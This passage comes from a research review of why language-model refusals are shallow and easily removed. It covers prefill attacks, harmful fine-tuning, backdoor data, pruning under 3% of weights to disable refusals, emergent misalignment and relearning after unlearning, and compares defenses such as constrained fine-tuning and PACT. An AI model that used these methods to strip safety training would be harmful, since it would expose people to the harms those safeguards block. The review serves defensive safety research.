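At the start of training rₜ is 1, so wₜ is 1 and the method is identical to ordinary fine-tuning. As the model moves toward the training answer, rₜ grows and wₜ shrinks. If the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.01 to 0.5, for example, rₜ is 50. The weight is then still 0.81 with βₜ = 0.1, and training continues almost as usual, but with βₜ = 2 it is 0.0008, and the token contributes almost nothing. Qi and colleagues also derive the objective from reinforcement learning with a separate drift penalty of strength βₜ at each position.

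They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model answered 4.6% of requests harmfully, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 8.1% instead of 79.5% with the obedience data, and 10.9% instead of 90.9% with the backdoor. A Gemma model gave similar results.

Other settings of β show how much of this depends on the opening. Every run with a β in this table also used warmup:

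| β for the first five tokens | β for later tokens | Harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5, then 2 | 0.1 | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the first five tokens, and harmful answers fall from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is the best evidence for Qi and colleagues' second premise, because it shows that harmful fine-tuning has to change the opening to remove refusals, at least when the test has no prefill. The fourth row gives less support for a special role for the opening, because a moderate limit on every token protected the model nearly as well from the harmful examples. That limit did worse against the obedience data (17.1%) and the backdoor (24.3%),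 and reduced accuracy slightly more. A run that restricted only the later tokens would complete the comparison.

Warmup matters here for a different reason than in ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint has no effect until the model has moved, so a large first step can break the refusals before the constraint starts to work. Without warmup, the constrained method ended at 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on the obedience data. On Samsum it ended at 23.1%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. With warmup the Samsum figure was 3.2%, hardly better than the 3.8% from warmup alone, so the constraint helps mainly against harmful data.

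These runs started from the same shallow Llama-2-7B-Chat as before, with the same token depth, but whether its refusals lasted depended on the training method. In the earlier formula for N, the effort needed for removal, the constraint changes the optimizer A but not the model. Recovery training changes the model itself, so any copy of the weights includes the change.

A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can impose the constraint, as Qi and colleagues suggest. But anyone who downloads the weights can use the ordinary objective instead and remove the refusals in as few steps as before. The 4.6% is therefore good evidence of how fine-tuning removes Llama-2's refusals, but little evidence of how firmly they were established.

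If low token depth were the only reason alignment is easy to remove, adding deeper alignment to the constraint should help little, because the constraint already protects the tokens that matter. The results with warmup roughly fit this prediction. The deeper model under the constraint gave 5.2% harmful answers after harmful fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues saw no consistent improvement from the combination. Without warmup, however, depth reduced the constrained method's rate from 29.1% to 9.4%. Depth seems to be a useful backup when training has partly damaged alignment in the opening tokens but hasn't yet removed it from later ones.

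### Protecting refusals at every position

Five tokens is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* left the first five tokens of every response out of training, and the model adapted less well to the new task because the early tokens of many harmless examples contain information needed for it.

Several methods from 2026 instead protect particular tokens, wherever they occur in a response. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) limits changes to the scores of a predefined set of safety tokens during fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* does something similar with fifty safety tokens it identified by comparing aligned and base models. Adding a constant to those tokens' scores in the Qwen base model reduced harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while adding it to the scores of fifty random tokens had no such effect. Suppressing the safety tokens raised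 the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%.

The paper compared its method, PACT, with the five-token constraint on newer models. The training data contained 4,500 mathematics problems and 500 harmful examples. These are the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard list of requests:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Five-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
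| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The five-token constraint protects these models much less than it protected Llama-2. It also stopped Qwen from learning the mathematics, leaving its accuracy at 56.0%, about where it started. However, the training differed as well as the models. Qi and colleagues' harmful run lasted about 50 steps with batches of 64, whereas this one made three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of two, using low-rank adaptation. The gap between the constrained Qwen model and PACT also varies by test. On StrongREJECT, another list of harmful requests, the constrained model gave 10.9% harmful answers and PACT gave 9.3%.

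PACT's ablations suggest that its advantage comes mostly from correcting the predictions it tries to preserve, rather than from covering every position. In a run on news classification, penalizing all changes from the aligned model's predictions left the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and giving the most distinctive tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the correction lowered it to 10.5%.

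The correction was necessary because the aligned model is itself shallow. Partway through a harmful training answer, it no longer gives refusal words much probability, so penalizing departures from its predictions preserves the wrong behavior. PACT also collects the aligned model's predictions from the response so far, without the user's request, and mixes the two sets, most strongly at the beginning of the response. Performance was stable whether full-strength mixing covered 8 tokens or 128, and the researchers connect this with the fact that refusals usually appear within the first five to ten. Low token depth thus hampers a defense against fine-tuning, but most of the protection still seems to be needed at the start of the response.

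*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also changes the fine-tuning objective to preserve refusals. Like the five-token constraint, these methods protect a model only if the person training it chooses to use them.

*ShallowDefend* changes the model by moving the safety decision to a later position, after the written assessment of the user's intent. The paper reports that overwriting the decision could make the response safer or less safe, and that a forced refusal gave a safe response every time, even before the reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the decision from the format, the model became less safe against human attackers than the undefended model. Harmful fine-tuning might still undo this defense as quickly as it undoes an ordinary refusal, since examples in which the decision is always to comply would directly train the model to change the one or two words that state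 it.

### Token depth after fine-tuning

Researchers usually test durability by sending a fine-tuned model harmful requests without a prefill. A model can pass that test even if fine-tuning has removed the little token-level depth its alignment had. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefilled Llama 3.1 8B on 382 AdvBench requests and got harmful answers 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 78.4% after ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. The paper's restoration method lowered the rate to 63.0%, the best result among the defenses compared but still well above the original 47.4%.

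This is some evidence against the assumption, made for models A and C, that ordinary fine-tuning damages only the opening of a response. When a prefill supplies the opening, any further rise in harmful answers must come from changes to what follows.

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) ran prefill tests on models fine-tuned with 10% harmful data under various defenses. With two of the existing defenses, harmfulness rose steadily as the prefill grew longer. The paper's method, which trains the model to give refusals that fit the context, had the lowest harmfulness at every length. A version that used stock refusals got worse faster. Depth may therefore depend partly on the kind of refusal the model learns, as well as on where in the response it learns to refuse.

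Developers can also restore depth after fine-tuning on a task has weakened a model's safety. Bach and colleagues did this with further training aimed at the tokens that the model's base model favored. Prefill attacks then succeeded 44.5% of the time, less often than with the other methods they tried. The model's alignment was deeper than it had been after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the restored depth would last through another round of fine-tuning.

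## Whether small or localized weight changes explain easy removal

Qi and colleagues argued that alignment is easy to remove because it governs so few tokens. Another common explanation is that refusals depend on few weights, or on few directions in which the weights could change, so a little training can disrupt them. This explanation requires that a small set of weights produces the refusals and that fine-tuning removes them by changing that set. Experiments on Llama-2 chat models in 2024 partly support the first claim and count against the second.

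### Weights that only refusals need

A refusal uses general abilities too, since a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can decline it. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* therefore looked for weights that matter for refusals and for little else. The researchers gave each weight W an importance score

I(W) = E[ |W × ∂L/∂W| ],

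where L is the negative log-probability of a response. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. They calculated it once on refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written and once on ordinary instructions with their answers. They took the weights in the top q% for refusals, dropped any that were also in the top p% for ordinary answers, and set the rest to zero. They searched over many values of p and q.

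When less than 3% of the weights were set to zero, almost none of the model's responses to 100 AdvBench requests contained a recognizable refusal. Average accuracy on six standard question-answering tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Zeroing less than 1% of the weights was enough when an attacker added a string of odd characters to the request or sampled several responses without the usual safety instruction.

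The researchers ran a similar experiment on directions. For each weight matrix W, they found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and those that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then subtracted

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W,

where I is here the identity matrix, Π_s keeps only the refusal directions and I − Π_u discards whatever lies along the ordinary ones. Subtracting fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, removed most refusals. In one run, 71% of responses to plain requests and 97% of responses to requests with odd characters contained no refusal, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

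These figures leave out the weights that refusals share with other tasks. When the researchers zeroed the weights with the highest refusal scores, without sparing those that ordinary answers also use, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly chance level. Removing only the most important refusal direction lowered accuracy to 38%. So the 3% covers only the refusal weights that ordinary tasks don't need, and the full set is larger.

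The researchers found the 3% almost as well by scoring weights on only the words that decline, such as "I am sorry", as by scoring them on the full refusal. That fits with low token depth, but it would also happen if the same weights supported the refusal throughout.

### Freezing two-thirds of the network

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing these weights, preventing them from changing should protect the refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that ordinary tasks also use. These were the shares of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse:

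| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The best results in the earlier experiment came from roughly the top 5% of weights on each list, so freezing 19% should have covered the isolated set several times over. Yet freezing 19% made no difference after 50 or 100 training examples. Freezing 67% clearly helped after ten examples, but not after more. Even that delay may have little to do with safety, because a model with two-thirds of its weights frozen may learn anything more slowly. Freezing an equally large random set of weights would show how much of the delay is specific to refusals.

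The percentages probably overstate how harmful the models became, because they count every response without a stock refusal phrase. The 2023 study used a judge that looked for actual harm, and it reported 16.1% for the same model after a full pass through Alpaca. But every row of the table was scored the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain why freezing failed.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. For example, suppose "I", which begins a refusal, has a score of 5 as the first token of the response and "Sure" has a score of 3. Freezing every weight that contributes to the 5 preserves the tendency to refuse, but training can still raise "Sure" to 7 through other weights. With 67% of the weights frozen, about two billion were free to change. Training can work with far fewer, since reinforcement learning has improved a model's mathematics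 by changing just 13 parameters.

The importance score may have missed some of the weights most useful to an attacker. It multiplies the gradient by the weight's current value, so a weight near zero scores near zero however strongly the output responds to it. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.005, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 1 scores 0.1. The second scores twenty times higher, yet moving the first by a given small amount changes the loss five times as much. The score estimates the effect of deleting a weight, not of training it, so a list of weights that the model can't lose doesn't show which weights an attacker has to change.

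Localization therefore doesn't explain removal in this model. The 3% result shows that someone who can edit weights directly can disable refusals with a small edit, but fine-tuning can remove them without that edit.

### Alignment updates and later updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether the directions in which alignment changed the weights have any special connection to safety. They subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights in five Llama and Qwen models of one to seven billion parameters, then ranked the directions of the difference by strength. Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and calculated how much of each new update ΔW fell within the k strongest alignment directions:

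E_k = ‖P_k ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

where P_k keeps only the part of the update along those directions.

E_k rose in proportion to k for both harmful and mathematics fine-tuning, at the same rate as for randomly chosen directions. If harmful fine-tuning mostly reversed the alignment update, E_k would have been high for harmful training and lower for mathematics. The alignment directions still affected behavior more than random ones did. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along them improved accuracy more than keeping an equal amount along random directions, and keeping the same part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behavior in general.

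They also tried to filter the harm out of weight updates. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the part of such updates that lay along the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and accuracy, so it did not protect selectively against harm.

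Finally, they compared the dominant directions of the three updates. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had directions of its own, the largest overlap should have been between the alignment and harmful updates, which change safety in opposite ways. When they replaced general alignment with training on safe answers alone, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, which again did not support the idea.

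These findings and the 3% result can both be true, because the two experiments measured different things. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* deleted parts of a finished model to see which ones refusals depended on. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the changes that training made. A model could have a small component that only refusals depend on, even if no kind of training concentrates on it. The overlap measure would also tend to miss a small component, since it compares the directions that make up most of an update. A safety-specific component that contributed 1% of the squared norm would hardly show up.

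According to both papers, most of what supports refusals also supports other behavior, and both provide evidence that fine-tuning does not simply reverse what alignment did. No more of the weight change from harmful fine-tuning lay along the strongest alignment directions than along random ones, and its dominant directions overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of alignment. The small size of an alignment update would explain its easy removal if fine-tuning only had to reverse it, but these results suggest that fine-tuning mostly produced harmful behavior by changing the weights in other ways.

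Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity. But Pan and colleagues described several safety directions in 2025, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce heavily overlapping activity.

### How a harmless direction becomes harmful

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, keep the idea that alignment is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, but explain its loss by the path that training takes. They measure alignment as the average log-probability that a model gives to good responses. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of alignment is about

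½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher matrix, calculated here on alignment data. Its diagonal entries are the sensitivities Fᵢ used earlier to choose which weights to train. A direction is sharp if a small movement along it changes the outputs a lot, and flat if it doesn't.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusals. If only a few directions are sharp, this training can't be moving the weights at random, because a random movement would barely change them along those directions. In a space of n dimensions, a random movement puts on average a share d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions. With 100 sharp directions and seven billion weights, that is about one part in 70 million.

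Springer and colleagues argue that even if the first update avoids the sharp directions, later ones won't, because the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Let x be a weight that alignment doesn't depend on and y one that it does. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − 0.1xy.

At the start, the fastest way to lower L is to raise x and leave y alone. Once x has grown, raising y also lowers L, so training begins to move y. After training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². The loss of alignment is ½λy², where λ is the sharpness of the y direction:

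| Training time | x | y | Alignment lost, λ = 100 | Alignment lost, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0078 | 0.000078 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time quadruples y and multiplies the loss of alignment by 16. A model that showed almost no damage halfway through training could therefore be badly damaged by the end. Springer and colleagues explain safety failures that look sudden this way.

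The general argument has the same form. With g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, the weights after time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³.

Suppose g has almost no component in the sharp directions but Hg does. Springer and colleagues call the strength of Hg's component, weighted by sharpness, the curvature coupling γ. Movement in the sharp directions then grows as t², and the loss of alignment is at least about γ²t⁴/8. If the training data push the weights in the sharp directions from the start, as harmful examples might, the movement grows as t and the loss of alignment as t². The loss then starts sooner, but doubling the time multiplies it by only 4.

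This account explains removal by sharpness and coupling rather than by the size of the weight change. The last two columns of the table describe the same weight change, yet the damage differs a hundredfold. The formula also doesn't include the size of the change that alignment made to the base model. A large alignment update could therefore be easy to undo if it left the model in a sharp region, and a small one could last if it left the model in a flat region.

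### The evidence for the fourth-power law

The law assumes that the aligned model is the best possible at the alignment task, although an appendix relaxes this. It also treats training as a smooth flow of infinitely small steps. It applies only early in training, but after enough time has passed for the bending to outweigh any small initial push toward the sharp directions.

The proof also has a gap. It combines a loss of order t⁴ with an error term of order t³, which is larger when t is small. At t = 0.1, t⁴ is 0.0001 and t³ is 0.001. As written, the proof therefore doesn't guarantee any loss of alignment in the period it covers. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its alignment loss has no higher-order terms. Stronger assumptions about the flat directions might repair the general argument.

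Springer and colleagues didn't measure the growth of damage over time or the coupling, which they say would take too much computation. Their experiments tested other parts of the account, starting with F, which they estimated from 100 safe responses after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. A few directions had most of the sensitivity, but an average of 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero directions, so much of this concentration was inevitable. They didn't estimate F for other tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, where the same pattern might appear.

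They then tested whether sharpness predicts which training data do damage. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each weight change by applying the alignment-loss formula above, without the ½, to the compressed weights. A judge rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama's rating was 1.11 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised it to 1.38–1.77 with mathematics or conversation summaries, 3.65–3.82 with bad medical or financial advice, and 4.51 with openly harmful examples. The overlap scores separated the bad advice and the harmful examples from the harmless data, as the theory predicts.

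The overlap scores failed on another dataset, 100 ordinary-looking Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap score was similar to that of harmless data. The scores also didn't clearly track harmfulness when the researchers trained with LoRA. Because the overlap score rises with the square of the weight change, the damaging datasets might have scored higher only because they changed the weights more. Dividing each score by the squared norm of the weight change would separate the effect of sharpness from that of size.

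Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under their conditions, but those conditions didn't always hold in their own experiments. After LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, Llama's harmfulness was 1.10, no higher than before.

Qi and colleagues' warmup experiment is also hard to reconcile with the curvature account. Smaller steps at the start prevented most of the damage from Samsum training, even though training then continued at full speed for hundreds of steps. If damage grew with total training time along a smooth path, warmup should only have delayed it. Smaller steps also bring real training closer to the idealized flow the theory assumes, so they should have made its prediction more accurate. In that model, at least, abrupt early steps seem to have done more harm than gradual bending. The curvature account is plausible, and the objection to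 relying on an update's initial direction is sound, but nobody has yet shown that curvature is the main reason refusals disappear.

### Small updates with broad effects

Small weight changes can affect behavior broadly, which suggests that they aren't necessarily superficial. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a rank-1 LoRA update was enough to cause it.

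*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice using a single rank-1 adapter, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of answers that were coherent but misaligned rose sharply. The weight change had the lowest possible rank, yet it altered answers well outside finance. It may not have been small by norm, however, because the researchers multiplied the adapter's output by 256.

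A broad change can also have a smaller norm than a narrow one. Suppose that every request for advice activates a general feature at strength 1, and that medical requests also activate a medical feature at strength 0.5. The model gives bad advice when the weighted sum of these features reaches 1, and both weights start at zero. To give bad advice only on medical requests, training would have to raise the medical weight to 2 and leave the general weight at zero. But gradient descent on medical examples raises both weights in proportion to the features, so it reaches the threshold with a general weight of 0.8 and a medical weight of 0.4. This change has a norm of about 0.9 instead of 2, but it also raises the sum for every other request for advice to 0.8, close to the threshold.

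Real training also seems to favor broad solutions, although norm may not be the reason. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cite Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than task-specific misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well.

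Even broad effects don't extend equally to every question. Li and colleagues trained six models on four kinds of harmful data and used the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to compare each test question with the training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misaligned answers by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. How far an update's effects spread therefore depends heavily on the data, and measuring the update's size or rank would not capture this.

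A broad effect also does not necessarily include the loss of refusals. Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment. But Springer and colleagues found that LoRA training on 100 examples of risky financial advice raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness on AdvBench from 1.11 to 4.71. The experiments used different models, tests and judges, so the training data may not explain the disagreement.

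Rao and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment. At first, 40 examples of good financial advice appeared to be enough, and later training on risky advice failed to bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Before this correction, recovery was similarly quick with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, so the lower rank hadn't made the behavior noticeably easier to remove.

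## Whether one underlying property explains all three measures

Neither low token depth nor a small weight change fully explains why refusals are easy to remove. All three could still result from a single property, and the best candidate is closeness to the base model. On this view, alignment training changes a model no more than necessary, and such a small change mainly affects the first tokens, alters the weights little and is easy to reverse.

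### The argument from closeness

Preference tuning rewards safe responses and penalizes drift from the original model. The easiest way to get safe responses with little drift is to change how responses to harmful requests begin, because the base model will complete a refusal once it has begun. Changing a few opening words should take only a small adjustment to the weights. The base model's ability to produce harmful answers remains intact, so a little more training brings them back.

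The argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Preference tuning keeps a model's outputs close to those of its starting model | Good, but supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty |
| Staying close confines the change to the opening | Partial |
| Staying close in outputs keeps the weight change small | Weak |
| A small weight change is easy to undo | Weak, with some evidence against |

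The best theoretical support for a link between closeness and the opening comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* Young analyzed training that minimizes

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL( P_θ ‖ P_base ),

where Harm(y) scores a response from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much harm counts relative to drift. Let hₜ be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. The harm information of token t is

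Iₜ = E[ Var( hₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) ],

or how much the choice of that token typically changes the expected harm. If the first k tokens settle whether a response is harmful, Iₜ is zero after token k. Training then puts no pressure on later tokens. For small λ, Young's result is that the divergence from the base model at token t is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ.

This explains a shallow profile if the opening determines the outcome. In the earlier two-choice example, the base model opened harmfully with probability 0.8 and then continued harmfully with probability 0.9. The harm information is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9², or about 0.13, for the opening and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07, for the continuation. If training could adjust the two choices freely, the second would diverge more than half as much as the first. Model A, whose second choice didn't change, is therefore not optimal for this objective, though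 it would be if the base model always continued a harmful opening harmfully. Real openings determine much of the outcome but not all of it, since the Llama-2 base model sometimes answered harmfully even after a stock refusal opening.

Even where the theory holds, a model's closeness to its base model does not determine its token depth. Doubling λ roughly doubles the distance the weights move and quadruples the divergence at every token. This scales up the whole divergence profile without changing where it drops, because Iₜ determines its shape. A model could therefore stay very close to its base model and still have a deep profile, if late tokens determine whether its responses are harmful, or move far from it and have a shallow one.

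The proof also solves for each token as if it had its own weights. A real network uses the same weights for every token, so a change that training makes to improve the opening can also affect later predictions. Young acknowledges other gaps, including that harm is a property of meaning and that a model may commit to harmful content early but express it through many token sequences.

The claim about weights is harder to defend. In Young's approximation, the weights move by about

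−λ F⁻¹ G,

where G is the gradient of expected harm and F measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. As with Zhu and colleagues' bound, the weights can therefore move a long way where the outputs are insensitive to them. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison also counts against the claim, since removing the drift penalty barely affected how many weights changed.

A small weight change makes alignment easy to remove only if later training reverses that change. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, later training mostly didn't reverse it. Fine-tuning also removed refusals even when the weights they depended on were frozen.

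The argument is right that safety training usually leaves a model able to write harmful answers, which helps explain both why a prefill works and why a few gradient steps can undo the training. But this ability doesn't determine either measure, since recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat far more resistant to prefills without removing any knowledge.

### Moving one measure at a time

Qi and colleagues, who popularized the token measure, allowed that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional". If they were right, it should be possible to find or build models that are deep on one measure and shallow on another. Four such combinations would count against a single property:

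| Combination | Nearest real case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deep in tokens, easily undone | Llama-2-7B-Chat after recovery training gave 4.5% harmful answers after a 40-token prefill but 55.2% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | Filled at a 50% threshold for removal |
| Shallow in tokens, hard to undo | None | Empty |
| Small update, persistent | A rank-1 adapter that taught risky financial advice resisted quick reversal once researchers matched answer lengths | Empty, because its norm may have been large |
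| Large update, fragile | Yi-6B lost and regained nearly all its accuracy on material it had been trained to forget | Partly filled, because the measured change was in internal activity |

The recovery-trained model is the clearest case, although its refusals lasted somewhat better than the original model's. Persistent backdoors don't count as examples of a small update, because a small training set can still produce a large weight change.

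The Yi-6B result comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut the model's accuracy on the chosen material from 78.9% to zero, and relearning brought it back to 78.2%. The distance between the model's internal activity and that of the original model was 31.66 after unlearning and 1.04 after relearning. Recovery required training that updated the weights. Prompts, jailbreaks and examples in the context did not reverse the forgetting, so the model looked secure to anyone who could only send it text.

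Other unlearning studies also suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide to how long it lasts. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the total distance that the weights moved with a score for where the update is concentrated. A good update, on this account, falls on weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoids those that other abilities need. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) has a theorem about directions in a model's internal activity. If the relearning data resemble the forgotten data, the share of a change that relearning reverses after T steps grows roughly as

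1 − exp( −c σₖ² T ),

where σₖ² is the strength of direction k in the model's activity on that material and c is a constant. Suppose two changes have the same size, but one lies along a direction of strength 1 and the other along a direction of strength 0.01. With cT = 3, relearning reverses 95% of the first change and 3% of the second. The theorem uses a linear approximation to training, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast.

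*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) even found that larger changes went with easier recovery. Across 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those whose structure had changed most on the target material tended to regain the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation was inevitable, because some versions had barely unlearned anything, so they had changed little and had little to regain. Versions whose general abilities had collapsed also regained little, which could easily be mistaken for durable unlearning.

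The "shallow but hard to undo" cell may be empty because researchers who build defenses against fine-tuning mostly measure fine-tuning, while those who study prefills mostly measure prefills. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) studies SpecDef, a method for making models resist further training. SpecDef worked about as well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without prior unlearning as with it, although weaker settings were enough after one particular unlearning method. Someone could therefore try to fill the cell by applying SpecDef to an ordinary chat model that fails after a short prefill, then checking whether the prefill still works.

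The same researchers found that none of the established unlearning methods they tested could prevent relearning once they tried enough learning rates. A model that seems durable may therefore no longer count as hard to undo once someone tunes the attack properly.

### Token depth and weight-change size

Researchers have studied the link between token depth and weight-change size much less than the link between either one and removability. Young's approximation connects them only through λ, and the theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* assumes a limit on how far the weights move. Neither compares measured weight changes with measured token depth.

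The size of the weight change and the divergence profile aren't necessarily linked, because the rotation that Zhu and colleagues used changes the weights but not the profile. Ordinary training wouldn't perform such a rotation, so the two might still correlate in practice.

A useful comparison would have to separate stronger suppression across the whole response from a shift in suppression toward later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Compared with standard DPO, its staged version of preference tuning roughly tripled the total suppression. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, a factor of 2.7, and the model also resisted prefills better. The paper describes this as deeper alignment. But suppression grew by a similar factor overall and deep in the response, which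 is what a stronger push on every token would produce. The alignment became deeper as measured by a fixed threshold, but the share of suppression that falls late in the response hardly changed.

If the staged version also moved the weights further, stronger training overall might explain both results. If it moved them no further, staging would be a way to increase token depth without increasing the size of the update. Recording token depth and update size throughout a single run wouldn't settle the question, because both start at zero and tend to grow during training. Comparing finished models with equal weight-change norms but different token depths would be more informative.

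*LoX* (2025) offers a way to vary the size directly. The method strengthens an aligned model against fine-tuning by enlarging part of its alignment update:

W = W_base + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW),

where Proj_k keeps the k strongest directions and k is the smallest number that preserves the model's safety. No training is involved, so an experimenter could raise α gradually and measure all three quantities at each setting. More durable refusals wouldn't by themselves show that size matters, since the larger update also changes the outputs and could make refusals more likely at every token.

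### A test from psychology

Psychologists' standard method for deciding whether several tests measure the same trait comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring a trait agree. Discriminant validity means that they agree with one another more than with measurements of other traits, so a test can fail by correlating too strongly with something it was supposed to differ from.

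Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Its sense-of-humor questions had a correlation of 0.31 with its questions about recognizing other people's mental states, but 0.48 with reading comprehension questions from a test of general mental ability. So although the parts of the social test correlated with each other, this was no good reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

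The researchers who want to combine token depth, weight-change size and removability are in a similar position. They would need to measure all three on many models and do the same for a second trait. Suppose they also train each model to answer in French. They can measure the token depth of that habit by starting responses in English and seeing whether the model switches back, and its removability by counting the English examples needed to undo it. These are invented correlations with the amount of training needed to remove refusals:

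| Compared with | If the measures share a depth of alignment | If removal mostly reflects how fast models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth of refusals | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Training needed to remove the French habit | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Token depth of the French habit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, a model that keeps its refusals longer also keeps its French longer. The experiment would then have measured how slowly the model learns rather than anything specific to alignment.

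Weight-change size would automatically fail this test if a model learned both behaviors in one training run, because refusing and speaking French would share one weight change and therefore one score. The test needs either a separate training run for each behavior or a reliable way to divide the change between them. Published chat models have neither, since their developers taught them refusals, conversation and formatting together.

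No one appears to have run the full test on language models. The best convergent evidence is that recovery training improved resistance to both prefills and harmful fine-tuning, though by very different amounts. The discriminant evidence is worse, because one refusal undid most of the harmful fine-tuning, so easy removal may not be specific to safety training.

### Comparisons across many models

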